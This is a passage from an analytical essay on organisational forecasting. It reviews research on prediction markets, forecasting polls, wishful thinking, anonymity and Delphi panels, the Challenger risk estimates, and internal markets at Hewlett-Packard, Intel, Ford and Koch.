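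These findings are consistent with those of Hanson, Oprea and Porter because the two teams studied different behaviour. Traders can allow for colleagues who push the price in a predictable direction, but not for a fact that someone has withheld, because they don't know which way it would move the price. Missing facts may be the more common problem in companies. The information that would show a launch date to be unrealistic is often split between two departments, neither of which knows that its half matters.

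### Wishful thinking when money is at stake

The traders described so far had little reason, apart from their winnings, to hope for one outcome over another. Seybert and Bloomfield (2009), in *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*, gave some of their traders such a reason. They distinguished wishful thinking, which is believing that a desirable event is more likely than it is, from wishful betting, which is staking more on it than one's beliefs justify. Earlier research had found only weak and disputed evidence for wishful thinking but strong evidence for wishful betting.

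In their two experiments, trading turned wishful betting into wishful thinking. When a trader bet heavily on a hoped-for outcome, others assumed the trader had favourable information and raised their own estimates instead of correcting the bias. By the end, people's beliefs were more wishful than they would have been without the market. Suppose an employee thinks a launch has a 60% chance of being on time but bets as if it were 75%, because backing the product feels good. Colleagues see the purchase and infer that she has heard good news. If the company then polls its staff in private, their sincere answers will be higher than before the market opened, and anonymity will not lower them.

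Scoring and feedback are supposed to correct sincere optimism over time. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, tested this on American football fans, who predicted games every week of the 2008 National Football League season. The researchers rewarded accuracy, and the fans learned the results within days. Yet the fans overestimated their favourite teams all season, by as much after four months as after four weeks. By comparing fans with different preferences and teams with different opponents, the researchers showed that the fans' wishes caused the error. If fans had known more about their own teams, for example, their predictions for those teams should have been more accurate.

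Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, tested whether a larger reward for accuracy would remove fans' optimism. They offered participants either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting the winner of a single game. About half predicted a game involving their favourite team, and the rest predicted a game between two teams they had no feelings about. Even with $50 at stake, fans were much more likely than neutral participants to pick the fans' favourite team. Many of the optimists gave later answers suggesting that they believed their predictions.

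Like employees, fans are attached to a side they chose themselves. They lack the inside knowledge that might help employees judge better, but they had a far better chance to learn because they got a clear result every week. A software team may get only a few launch dates a year, and the staff of an AI developer may wait many years to find out whether their forecast of a rare accident was right. If fans stayed optimistic despite prompt feedback and cash, a quarterly prize is unlikely to make employees less so.

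### Seeing other people's answers

Market prices show everyone what others think. Organisers of a forecasting poll can choose whether to show participants the answers so far, and experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether they should.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about subjects such as geography and crime. Everyone answered each question five times. Between rounds, some saw none of the others' answers, some saw the average and some saw every answer. When students saw the average or the individual answers, their own answers converged, but the group's estimate did not become more accurate. They also became more confident, as though the growing agreement were new evidence.

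Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that social influence could improve a group's estimates. They recruited 1,360 people online for estimation tasks and arranged most of them in networks. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average became more accurate as people revised their answers. Participants whose first answers were closest to the truth revised them least, so the others moved towards them. When everyone could see one particular participant's answers, the group moved towards them, whether or not they were accurate.

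The four employees used earlier to illustrate diversity, whose projects finish on time 35% of the time, show how this works.

| How they revise | New forecasts | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees anything | 40, 50, 70, 80 | 60 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the mean | 50, 55, 65, 70 | 60 |
| The same, but the most accurate employee stays put | 40, 55, 65, 70 | 57.5 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the most hopeful | 60, 65, 75, 80 | 70 |

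In the second row the group is no more accurate, though a manager would see much closer agreement. The improvement in the third row depends on the doubter being more confident than everyone else, which is plausible when people estimate quantities in a photograph. At work, the person who refuses to change their estimate may be the most senior or have the most to lose, which makes the result in the fourth row more likely.

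The order of answers matters too. Suppose the same four people answer one at a time, and each person after the first reports the midpoint between their private estimate and the average of the answers so far. If the 80% employee goes first, followed by those who privately think 40%, 50% and 70%, they report 80%, 60%, 60% and 68%. The mean is 67% instead of 60%, because the first answer is counted again in each later one.

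Da and Huang (2020), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, found this effect on Estimize, a website where users forecast companies' earnings. Users who looked at more public information, including other people's estimates, gave less weight to their private knowledge. Their own forecasts improved, but the site's consensus became less accurate because it missed some of that knowledge. People who look things up may differ from those who don't, so the researchers worked with Estimize to hide information for randomly chosen stocks and users. The consensus was more accurate when this information was hidden, and in November 2015 the site began hiding earlier estimates.

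Estimize is closer to a workplace than a room of students guessing at geography, because its users forecast real business results and knew different things about them. The Estimize results suggest that a company should collect everyone's first forecast before showing them the official one or each other's. Discussion afterwards may still help if people exchange reasons. But hiding forecasts protects only the knowledge that staff do not already share, and employees have usually heard the official forecast many times before a poll opens.

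### Markets against forecasting polls

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest randomised comparison of prediction markets and polls. More than 2,400 volunteers forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons of a tournament. The researchers assigned some volunteers to double-auction markets and others to polls, where they stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and saw their Brier scores.

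Market prices beat the simple average of the poll answers in both seasons. The team polls beat the markets when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was greatest early in long questions, when a company can still change its plans.

Two of these adjustments need records that a company may not have. A fully anonymous poll cannot weight people by past accuracy. Recalibration usually moves an average away from 50%, because averages of many people's forecasts tend to be too cautious. If staff share a hopeful bias, this could make the average less accurate. For example, if the actual rate is 35%, squaring the odds moves a forecast of 60% further from it, to 69%. The company would need its own record of finished projects to learn which way to adjust.

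Polls did even better in a small laboratory comparison. For *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups* (2001), Chen, Fine and Huberman brought groups of eight to thirteen Stanford students to Hewlett-Packard's laboratories for five sessions. The students had to identify which of ten equally likely states the experimenters had drawn. Each student saw a few balls from an urn that held three balls for the true state and one for each of the others. In the market stage, the students traded contracts on the states. In the polling stage, with fresh draws, they divided 100 tickets among the states, and their pay rose with the number they placed on the true state.

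The researchers compared each method's probabilities with those of an imaginary observer who had seen every ball, using a measure on which zero is a perfect match. Treating all ten states as equally likely averaged 1.69 across the sessions, the market's last prices averaged 1.18, and the combined poll answers averaged 0.51. The poll beat the market in all five sessions, though only narrowly in the first. The few traders in the market made too few trades to pool what they knew.

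This result depends on how Chen and colleagues combined the answers. They multiplied the students' probabilities together and rescaled them to add up to 100%, which is correct if each person has independent evidence. If ten people start from even odds and each finds separate evidence that justifies a 60% forecast, their combined evidence justifies about 98%. But if all ten reached 60% by watching the same demonstration, the combined forecast should still be 60%, and this method would make an overoptimistic staff look almost certain.

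Evidence from large public markets has not settled the matter. Dan Schwarz, who created Google's current internal market and later became chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus, reviewed them in Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026). Sports account for roughly 90% of trading on Kalshi, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections for more than 80% on Polymarket. In an interview with the magazine's Clara Collier, published as *Behind the scenes*, Schwarz said he thinks Metaculus, which collects forecasts without betting, is more accurate than the markets but slower to react. He cannot prove it, he said, because Metaculus asks harder questions. By his account, even the best forecasters do little better than chance on questions about the future of AI but are nearly perfect on macroeconomic ones. Without random assignment like Atanasov's, differences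 in scores between sites may mostly reflect differences in their questions.

### Careers, loyalty and equity

Laboratory participants are mostly strangers who go home after a few hours. The Chapman students earned between about $16 and $54 a session on average, and the Milan participants about €16. A student who put 40 tickets on the wrong state lost a few dollars, and no manager saw the mistake. The experiments therefore measure how well people pool information when candour can't hurt their careers.

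The football studies come closest to testing the effect of loyalty, but a fan who privately expects a defeat has no obligation to the team afterwards. Becker's participants could also stand by an accurate answer without letting anyone down. An employee who forecasts a failure, however, may be predicting that a friend's work will not hold up, or that they themselves spent two years on the wrong design.

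Employees who own shares in their company can have far more money at stake than experimenters have offered. If an engineer holds $500,000 of stock and a serious product failure would cut its value by a tenth, she would lose $50,000, which is 1,000 times the larger prize that Simmons and Massey offered. She has a strong reason to hope for success and, if investors or executives might see her forecast, a reason to give a high number whatever she believes. Experimenters assign such interests briefly and at random, whereas employees choose theirs when they take the job, and those who lose faith in the company can sell their shares and leave before the next poll.

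## What anonymity changes in what people report

An employee who forecasts that her own project will be late risks an argument with her manager and perhaps the loss of a promotion. If nobody can trace the forecast to her, those risks disappear, but she is still as attached to the project and owns as many shares. Anonymity should therefore close the gap between what staff believe and what they report, without correcting the error in their shared beliefs. In the earlier example, staff who had raised their answers to 75% would now enter the 60% they privately expect, which is still 25 points too high.

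This prediction assumes that fear is the main thing that stops people from saying what they believe. The evidence supports it only in part.

### Speaking under one's own name

In *The Effects of Feedback Accountability on Upward Appraisal Ratings*, Antonioni (1994) found that employees who gave their names rated their managers higher than those who rated anonymously. *Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007) reports a similar result from business students who played supervisors and rated an invented subordinate. When the subordinate had done a clerical task badly, students rated him more leniently if they expected to give him feedback or had seen his rating of himself, and most leniently if both were true. Hiding names would remove only the first influence. An employee who has seen the official forecast before entering her own would still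 be in much the same position as a student who has seen the self-rating.

Anonymous raters may be harsher rather than more honest, so their lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate. Forecasts of whether a project will finish on time are easier to judge because they can eventually be compared with the outcome.

In 1993 the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee decided to begin releasing transcripts of its meetings. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, modelled how members who care about their careers would behave in public and in private, then tested the model on a dataset they built from the committee's deliberations. They found that the decision changed members' incentives to dissent, making them less likely to disagree with a proposal aloud and then vote for it anyway. In a summary for VoxEU, they add that off-the-cuff remarks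 and interruptions were frequent before 1993, and that members relied more on prepared statements afterwards.

Members had always known which colleague was speaking, so the study measures the effect of a wider audience rather than of anonymity. Some of the disagreement may also have moved into conversations before the meeting. Still, the study suggests that employees who speak freely to their own manager could become guarded if they think investors or journalists will read their forecasts.

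### Silence without fear

*Organizational Silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000), a theoretical paper, argued that silence about problems can spread through an organisation when staff come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) looked for such beliefs in four studies, starting with interviews at a large corporation and moving on to surveys. Employees held back even suggestions that would have helped the company. Some expected their careers to suffer, while others followed unexamined rules, such as not raising a problem without solid data or a solution, or not embarrassing the boss in front of others. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as saying that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place".

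An anonymous suggestion box does little to help an employee who thinks she should not raise a problem she cannot solve. A forecasting poll may help more, because the company has asked her for a number and she need not offer a solution. In that case, being asked helps her to be candid, and the poll might have worked almost as well with her name attached.

### The Space Shuttle estimates

The physicist Richard Feynman wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* as an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. None of the engineers' estimates whose origin Feynman describes was given under a promise of anonymity, and at least one person had argued his case openly, so the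 gap is not clear evidence that fear had kept the engineers' views hidden.

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had to decide whether to fit the space shuttle with explosive charges so that ground controllers could destroy it if it was falling towards a city. He had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25, and put the danger for the shuttle at about 1 in 100. According to a lecture by Feynman (1987), Ullian made this argument to senior NASA officials, who answered that the figure was 1 in 100,000.

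Feynman asked to discuss the space shuttle's main engines with engineers and no managers, but managers came too. He asked four people each to write down the probability that an engine failure would make a flight fail. Three engineers wrote about 1 in 200. The fourth, a manager, wrote that he could not quantify it, then said 1 in 100,000 when Feynman pressed him. Feynman then showed him the engineers' answers. Writing separately kept the engineers from following the manager's lead, but it did not hide who they were. They also answered after the Challenger accident, which may have raised their estimates.

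Engineers also disagreed among themselves. In the appendix, engineers at Marshall, the NASA centre where Feynman had handed out the paper, put the chance of engine failure at 1 in 300, about 33 times the 1 in 10,000 estimated by engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. The most pessimistic estimate therefore came from outside both organisations, though one consultant is slim evidence for the value of asking outsiders.

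Much of what NASA's management missed had little to do with fear. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, the agency preferred to pursue reliability through design and neglected quantitative risk analysis. It therefore had little occasion to ask engineers for probabilities. Workmen who assembled the booster rockets told Feynman about many problems they had noticed, but they had to report them in writing, and many did not know how to write a good memo. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, openly advised against launching in the cold, and their managers overruled them. Anonymity would not have helped the workmen write or made Thiokol's managers listen to their engineers. Feynman found that engineers and managers communicated well in the group responsible for the shuttle's computers.

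Even the engineers underestimated the risk, according to a reassessment by NASA's safety office at the Johnson Space Center that collectSPACE reported in 2011. The office estimated the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. The table shows what each estimate implied for those 25 flights.

| Estimate | Chance of loss on each flight | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
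|---|---|---|
| Managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% |
| Engineers | about 1 in 100 | 22% |
| Reassessment | 1 in 9, then 1 in 10 | 94% |

The single loss does not settle whether the engineers' estimate or the reassessment was closer to the true risk. But *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), which drew on 30 years of flights, also found that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes.

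The engineers' estimate was 1,000 times the managers', and if the reassessment is about right, the true risk was 10 times the engineers' estimate. Measured as a ratio, most of the official error would have been corrected by listening to the engineers. In percentage points, very little would have been, because the engineers' estimate was only 1 point higher than the managers' and still about 9 points too low. Ullian thought a risk of 1 in 100 justified the charges, so the engineers' figure was good enough for his decision, but an astronaut deciding whether to fly would have needed to know about the other 9 points.

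### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation designed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get forecasts from experts without the social pressures of a meeting. Panellists send in estimates anonymously. The organisers return a summary, ideally with the reasons behind the estimates, and the panellists may revise their own. After two or three rounds, the organisers average the final answers.

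Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, counted the studies that had compared Delphi panels with other methods. The panels were more accurate than traditional group meetings in five studies and less accurate in one. They were also more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, although only five of the 12 reported a significant improvement.

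Anonymity cannot explain Delphi's advantage over simple averages, because the people whose answers were averaged had also worked alone. It might explain the advantage over meetings, but Delphi also differs from a meeting in that everyone has to answer and nobody can interrupt. A closer test compares Delphi with the nominal group technique, in which people make private estimates, discuss them face to face, then make private estimates again. In the six studies that Rowe and Wright cite, nominal groups did better in two, Delphi did better in one, and there was no notable difference in three.

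In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) randomly assigned 227 students to 44 small groups, 11 for each of the four methods, and asked them ten factual questions. The methods did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Delphi, which is anonymous, beat ordinary meetings on two questions and matched them on the rest. The markets, which were also anonymous, did worse than meetings on three questions and better on none, and students liked them least. However, Graefe and Armstrong expected little group pressure because their meetings had no hierarchy. People have little to gain from anonymity when no boss is present, so these results may understate its value in a company.

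Delphi also depends on panellists knowing different things. One study found no benefit from it, which Rowe and Wright explain by noting that the panellists all had the same information. They also cite a survey in which 80% of entrepreneurs put their chance of success at 70% or better, while the survival rate for new businesses was as low as 33%. Some may have wanted to impress the interviewer, but entrepreneurs have no manager to please, so an anonymous survey would probably have received much the same answers.

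*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study conducted with 272 AI experts in late 2025. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) within five years if organisations took no additional measures. Saeri and colleagues caution that such figures summarise the panel's beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

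Some panellists may have worked for organisations with a commercial interest in AI. Saeri and colleagues argue that anonymous collection and aggregate reporting limited the influence of such interests. That is plausible for strategic optimism but not for sincere optimism. A company could ask staff whether they own shares and compare the average forecasts of owners and non-owners, but this would make each person easier to identify.

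Panels can also move towards agreement as people leave. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned*, a 2026 article on the method's limits, notes that panellists who drop out between rounds may dissent more than those who stay. If 15 employees say 70% and five say 30%, the average is 60%. If three of the doubters don't return, the average rises to about 65% without anyone changing their mind. The article also warns that panellists may endorse whatever seems professionally appropriate even when their answers are anonymous.

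### What anonymity costs

Fully anonymous forecasters get no credit for being right. *Accountability*, a paper on workplace feedback from several sources, argues that such feedback has little impact when raters are not accountable for its accuracy. An employee who will never see a score may type the first number that comes to mind, and one with a grudge may enter 0%. In a team of ten where the other nine say 60%, a single 0% lowers the average to 54%. The median, or middle answer, would still be 60%.

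Anonymity is also easier to break in small teams. Suppose five people forecast whether their product will ship on time, and the company publishes only their average, 70%. Four of them tell the manager their answers, which were 70%, 75%, 80% and 85%. The five answers must add up to 350 and those four add up to 310, so the manager can work out that the fifth person said 40%. Loyal employees have good reason to volunteer their answers, and each one who does makes the doubter's answer easier to work out.

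Rounding gives limited protection. If the company rounds averages to the nearest 10, a published 70% means the true average lies between 65% and 75%, which puts the fifth answer between 15% and 65%, so the manager still knows who the pessimist is. If the company published the median, 75%, he could learn only that the fifth person said 75% or less. But the median would also hide the warning from senior executives, and the fifth person may be the engineer who knows that nobody has started on a component.

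A larger group hides individual answers better, but a change in its membership can still reveal one. If ten people average 62% one week, and nine of them average 65% the next while the tenth is on holiday, anyone who assumes the nine kept their answers can work out that the tenth said 35%. The organisers can refuse to publish results for small groups or for groups that differ by one person. If only four people at an AI developer understand a particular safety test, the organisers could then never publish those four people's forecast separately.

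### An outside custodian

As a compromise, an outside custodian such as a university or an audit firm could score forecasts under pseudonyms. The custodian would check that participants work for the company and give each a code. Once the outcomes are known, it would score the forecasts, give more weight to people with good records and pay any prizes. The company would receive only combined forecasts, for groups above a minimum size. For more protection, one organisation could hold the list of names and codes and another the forecasts, so that neither alone could link a person to an answer.

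Hewlett-Packard identified its traders by number instead of name, and some Delphi studies keep individual answers from the people in charge. In *Expert Consensus Develops Multidisciplinary Pathway for Cancer Pain Management in Italy*, published in 2026, the steering committee received only aggregate data, and no member of the research team could see answers in identifiable form. But that study did not need to score anyone over time, so it needed no lasting link between people and their answers.

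Employees may also forecast better when they answer to a custodian rather than a boss. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993) summarises research by Tetlock showing that people who have to answer to someone for their decisions shift towards that person's view if they know it, and think more carefully if they don't. A custodian that cares only about accuracy could therefore encourage effort without encouraging agreement, provided that employees don't think it is acting for management.

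They might well do so, since the company pays the custodian. A court could also order the custodian to hand over the list of names, a risk anonymous forecasters don't face if nobody ever made a list. Giving more weight to forecasters with the best records also does little if everyone is equally overoptimistic.

Forecasters are harder to keep anonymous when they give reasons than when they give only numbers. Rowe and Wright recommend circulating every panellist's reasons, because in their experiment people who saw reasons improved more than people who saw averages. Saeri and colleagues used language models to help summarise experts' comments, and a custodian could use one to disguise an employee's writing style. But if only one engineer knows about the missing component, any summary that mentions it points to her. If the custodian leaves it out, management learns that staff doubt the date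 but not what to fix.

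## Company markets compared with official forecasts

Researchers cannot calculate an ideal price for a company market, as they can in a laboratory experiment, so they compare market prices with the forecasts of management or its experts. The markets did better than these forecasts in studies at Hewlett-Packard, Intel, Ford and Koch, though by modest margins and mostly on questions about sales or economic statistics.

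### Hewlett-Packard's sales markets

Hewlett-Packard ran twelve markets with the California Institute of Technology between 1996 and 1999. Chen and Plott reported the results in *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (2002). Each market had between 7 and 26 traders. The organisers chose people who they thought had different relevant information, such as a large customer's plans or how the company would set its prices. Most worked in marketing or finance. About five more in each market came from the company's research laboratories and knew little or nothing about the product. The organisers added them to keep trading active and because experiments suggested that uninformed traders help by interpreting what others do.

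One market forecast the staff's profit-sharing bonus, and the other eleven forecast a month's sales of a product, usually three months ahead. The organisers divided the possible results into eight to ten ranges and issued a contract for each, which paid $1 if the result fell in that range. They gave everyone some contracts and cash at the start, because the company did not want employees to lose money. Each market stayed open for a week, but only at lunchtime and from late afternoon until the next morning, so that trading would not distract people from work. Traders could not see each other's names, but every offer showed a code number that let them follow what that person did.

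Exactly one contract in each market would pay $1, but the prices always added up to more than $1. Chen and Plott therefore scaled the late prices down to add up to 100%, treated them as probabilities and calculated the sales they implied. Hewlett-Packard had an official forecast for eight of the twelve events. The table uses prices from the last half of the trades and gives sales of product A in dollars and all other sales in units.

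| Product and date of market | Actual sales | Official forecast | Market forecast | Official error | Market error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, November 1996 | 220 | 249 | 230 | +13.2% | +4.6% |
| B, January 1997 | 1,152 | 1,838 | 1,794 | +59.5% | +55.7% |
| C, May 1997 | 1,840 | 1,681 | 1,690 | −8.6% | −8.1% |
| D, May 1997 | 2,210 | 1,501 | 1,512 | −32.1% | −31.6% |
| B, May 1997 | 128 | 90 | 97 | −29.7% | −24.5% |
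| C, June 1997 | 2,002 | 2,084 | 1,861 | +4.1% | −7.0% |
| D, June 1997 | 1,788 | 1,786 | 1,746 | −0.1% | −2.3% |
| E, June 1997 | 166 | 119 | 125 | −28.3% | −24.9% |

The market came closer than the official forecast in six of the eight cases, but often only slightly. Its average error was 19.8%, compared with 22.0% for the official forecast, and half of that improvement came from product A alone. Chen and Plott tested the difference in six ways, varying how many late trades they counted and how they treated the highest range. If the market had been no better, an advantage this large would have arisen by chance between 2% and 8% of the time.

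The prices did better at showing which way the official forecast was wrong. In all eight cases, they implied a probability of more than half for the side of the forecast where actual sales fell. For product D in June, however, sales beat the official forecast by only two units, and the market's own sales estimate was on the wrong side of that forecast. Six of the eight markets ran in two batches, so they were not eight separate tests.

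In the first two cases, using the market forecast would have corrected most of the official error for product A but little of it for product B. The official forecast for product A was 29 too high, and the market forecast was 19 lower. For product B in January 1997, the official forecast was 686 units too high, and the market forecast was 44 units lower. If the market price shows what staff expected, the difference between their expectations and the official forecast made up about two-thirds of the error for product A and about 6% for product B, and staff shared the rest of the error.

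The market and the official forecast missed in the same direction in seven of the eight cases, and their percentage errors have a correlation of about 0.99. Some of this agreement reflects events that nobody could have foreseen, such as a customer suddenly cancelling an order. Some may also arise because the people preparing the official forecast used the market, which Chen and Plott say happened more than once, according to anecdotal evidence. Traders could not have copied the official figures because they did not learn them until trading had ended. If the official forecasters did use the market, their forecasts were probably better than they would have been otherwise, and the comparison understates what the traders contributed.

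Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts were too high three times and too low five times, so they were not especially optimistic. The company also used them to set quotas and pay, and a sales team that earns more for beating its quota has a reason to keep the forecast low. The results therefore show that the market modestly improved on forecasts that erred in both directions, not that it corrected official optimism.

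Every trader in the market on the profit-sharing bonus had a personal reason to hope for a high bonus. Prices implied a bonus of about 9.3%, and the company paid 8.8%. All four of Chen and Plott's methods of calculating the estimate gave a figure that was too high, but one small miss is not enough to establish a bias. There was no official forecast to compare it with.

The last three markets, in 1999, had no official forecast either and attracted only 12, 12 and 7 traders. Their sales estimates were off by 49%, 53% and 10%. Chen and Plott found that the outcomes of all twelve markets were consistent with the probabilities the prices implied, but with so few events their test could have detected only severe miscalibration.

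### Intel's betting pool

Hewlett-Packard had to recruit uninformed traders partly because people in a double auction need someone to trade with. A betting pool removes that need. Gillen, Plott and Shum (2017) designed one to forecast sales at Intel, described in *A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation*. It adapts the pari-mutuel betting used at racetracks, in which the winners divide the pooled stakes.

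A simplified pool might give 20 employees 100 tokens each to place on next quarter's sales of a chip. Suppose they put 300 tokens on sales below 90,000 units, 1,000 on sales between 90,000 and 110,000, and 700 on anything higher. Each range's share of the pool is its forecast probability, so the forecast is 15%, 50% and 35%. If sales exceed 110,000, the 2,000 tokens are split among the employees who bet on that range, who get back about 2.9 for each token they placed there. An employee who thinks there is a 50% chance of sales that high expects to get back about 1.4 tokens for each one she places on them. As she adds tokens, the forecast probability of high sales rises.

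A trader who buys a contract at 35% keeps that price whatever happens later, but the payout from a betting pool depends on the final totals. Someone who bets early in a pool has a reason to wait instead, because colleagues who follow her take a share of her winnings. If everyone waits until the last minute, nobody can learn from anyone else's bets. Gillen and colleagues say that the incentives in their version of the pool encourage people to reveal information in good time and help a consensus form.

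*A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation* reports that the system ran at Intel for a long time and forecast sales very accurately, especially over short horizons and in direct sales channels. This may be because staff who deal directly with customers see orders coming. That advantage would shrink over longer horizons, because customers have not yet decided what to buy.

It is less clear how often the pool beat Intel's own forecast. A working paper, *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* (2014), put the figure at 59%. The abstract of the published article says only that the pool was "often" more accurate. A win rate also doesn't show how large the errors were.

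Even 59% could be luck if the sample was small. Cowgill and Zitzewitz, who cite a 2013 version of the Intel study, count 46 combinations of product and period in it. If the 59% refers to those 46, the pool won 27 times. If the two forecasts were equally good, the pool would still win at least 27 times about 15% of the time. Hewlett-Packard's result, six wins out of eight, is about as likely to be matched or beaten by chance.

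### Ford's sales and Koch's economic statistics

Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied larger markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. Their 2013 draft names Koch, but the version published in 2015 calls it "Firm X". Both versions report that the markets beat experts at all three companies, reducing mean squared error (the average of the squared forecast errors) by up to about 25%. The detailed figures below come from the draft.

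Ford invited employees in marketing, engineering and vehicle design to forecast weekly sales of six vehicle lines, including the F-150 pickup truck and the Focus, in a prediction market. The company's expert forecasts were a demanding standard because Ford had produced them for many years and used them to plan production and parts orders. Each expert forecast came out 11 days before the week it covered. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared it with the market's forecast from just before its release, which gave them 78 comparisons over 13 weeks.

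The market's mean squared error was about 25% lower, so its typical miss was about 14% smaller. This is the best result among the four companies against a forecast that management took seriously, but it is not conclusive, because a difference this large would arise about 10% of the time if the two methods were equally accurate (p = 0.104).

Ford kept its official expert forecasts from nearly all the traders, so they could not simply copy them. To predict actual sales from the two forecasts, Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimated a weight of 0.67 for the market forecast and 0.38 for the expert forecast. The expert evidently knew things that the traders did not, and Ford could have done better by combining the forecasts than by using either alone.

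At Koch, a manager in strategic planning chose 58 employees with relevant expertise, and 57 of them took part. They made an average of 220 trades each, compared with 10 at Ford. Almost all the questions were about conditions and events outside the company, including unemployment, exchange rates, elections and the price of spandex in China.

Koch had no official forecasts of these events. Instead, an expert divided the possible results into ranges that seemed equally likely, or chose a threshold that the result seemed equally likely to land above or below. Cowgill and Zitzewitz treated these choices as the expert's forecast and compared them with prices from the first day of trading. The market's mean squared error was 8% lower than the expert's on questions with several ranges and 9% lower on questions with one threshold. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.002).

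The market faced an easier comparison at Koch than at Ford. Every trader could see the expert's ranges or threshold before trading, so traders started from the expert's forecast and only had to improve on it. Someone setting ranges for a betting question may also take less care than a forecaster whose figure determines how many trucks a factory builds.

Koch's prices showed almost no bias towards outcomes that were good for the company. The sample of 945 markets was large enough to rule out a bias of the size found at Google. A few topics stood out. Traders overestimated inflation, which Cowgill and Zitzewitz counted as good for a producer of basic materials, but they also overestimated unemployment, which counted as bad. Some such results will appear by chance across ten topics, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz saw no consistent theme in them.

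Prices in Koch's market were well calibrated from the start, although the manager who set it up had hoped it would correct his colleagues' overconfidence. He thought people tended to say that something would or would not happen, without considering probabilities or facing their mistakes afterwards. His colleagues may have been better forecasters than he feared, or they may have found it easier to think clearly about the price of spandex than about their own work.

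### Ford's forecasts of its own ideas

Ford also ran markets on possible new car features, with some of the same traders and the same software and small prizes. Each contract paid out if a focus group's interest in a feature, at a stated price, reached a set level. Focus groups are expensive and small, so Ford wanted to supplement them with its employees' judgment. It asked employees to predict the focus group's reaction rather than give their own opinion, hoping to reduce bias.

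Prices were much too high for most of the 48 features that Cowgill and Zitzewitz analysed. On the straight line they fitted to the trades, a feature priced at 50% had about a 26% chance of reaching the required level of interest, and one priced at 70% had about a 60% chance. Prices were more accurate for the most popular features. Features with only lukewarm support from employees appear never to have won over a focus group.

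More trading among the same employees did not remove the overpricing. It was just as clear in trades after the 25th, 50th or even 100th on a feature, and it also appeared where many people had sold as well as bought. The overpricing therefore does not seem to be just a result of every contract opening at 50%, which might have held up the prices of weak features if few people had traded.

It is harder to say whether the employees were optimistic. In Ford's markets, a trader who thought a feature would succeed always had to buy, so optimism about the company's ideas can't be distinguished from a general preference for buying over selling. Cowgill and Zitzewitz's draft describes an optimism bias at both Google and Ford, while the abstract of their 2015 article mentions a notable one only at Google. Employees may also have misjudged how hard focus groups are to please, without being particularly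 loyal to the features.

The data cover only the first 15 days. After that, Ford changed the rules so that contracts paid out according to the final market price instead of the focus group's verdict. Traders could then profit by guessing what other traders would think, whether or not customers liked the feature. The data therefore can't show whether the original market would have improved with practice.

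These inflated prices were still useful, because features with higher prices succeeded more often. A low price was especially informative because traders overrated most features. On the same fitted line, a feature priced at 30% had almost no chance of success. Ford said in a 2011 press release that trading in its features market had led it to decide against an in-car vacuum cleaner and a Ford-branded bicycle carrier.

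### From sales figures to one's own project

Comparing Ford's two markets is more informative than comparing companies, because the two markets had so much in common. Both had clear outcomes that the traders could not decide for themselves. But weekly sales had a history, so a trader with no special knowledge could look up recent sales of the F-150, forecast roughly the same again and seldom be far wrong. A feature that nobody had yet tried to sell had no such record, and employees had to rely on their own sense of its appeal.

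An engineer who is asked whether her component will be ready by June can look up how often similar components were late, if the company kept those figures. Otherwise she has to judge from the plan, which she may have helped to write.

Ford's sales traders also had 13 chances to learn from their results in a single quarter. More experienced traders were more likely to sell, and they earned higher returns. Only about a third of each week's traders traded again three weeks later, and those with good returns were more likely to do so. Biases visible in the early prices had disappeared by the end. A market on major product launches might need several years to produce 13 outcomes, and by then many of its traders would have changed jobs.

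Better accuracy does not prove that a market has corrected optimism, even for sales. Mean squared error equals the square of the average bias plus the variance of the remaining errors. Suppose an official forecast is 10% too high on average and its other errors have a variance of 300. Its mean squared error is 100 + 300 = 400. A market that pools more scattered information might cut the variance to 200 without changing the bias. Its mean squared error would then be 300, which is 25% lower, but its forecasts would still be 10% too high on average. Prices in Ford's sales market were only slightly too high, by an amount that could be chance. Koch's and Hewlett-Packard's successes also came on questions where there was little or no consistent optimism to remove.

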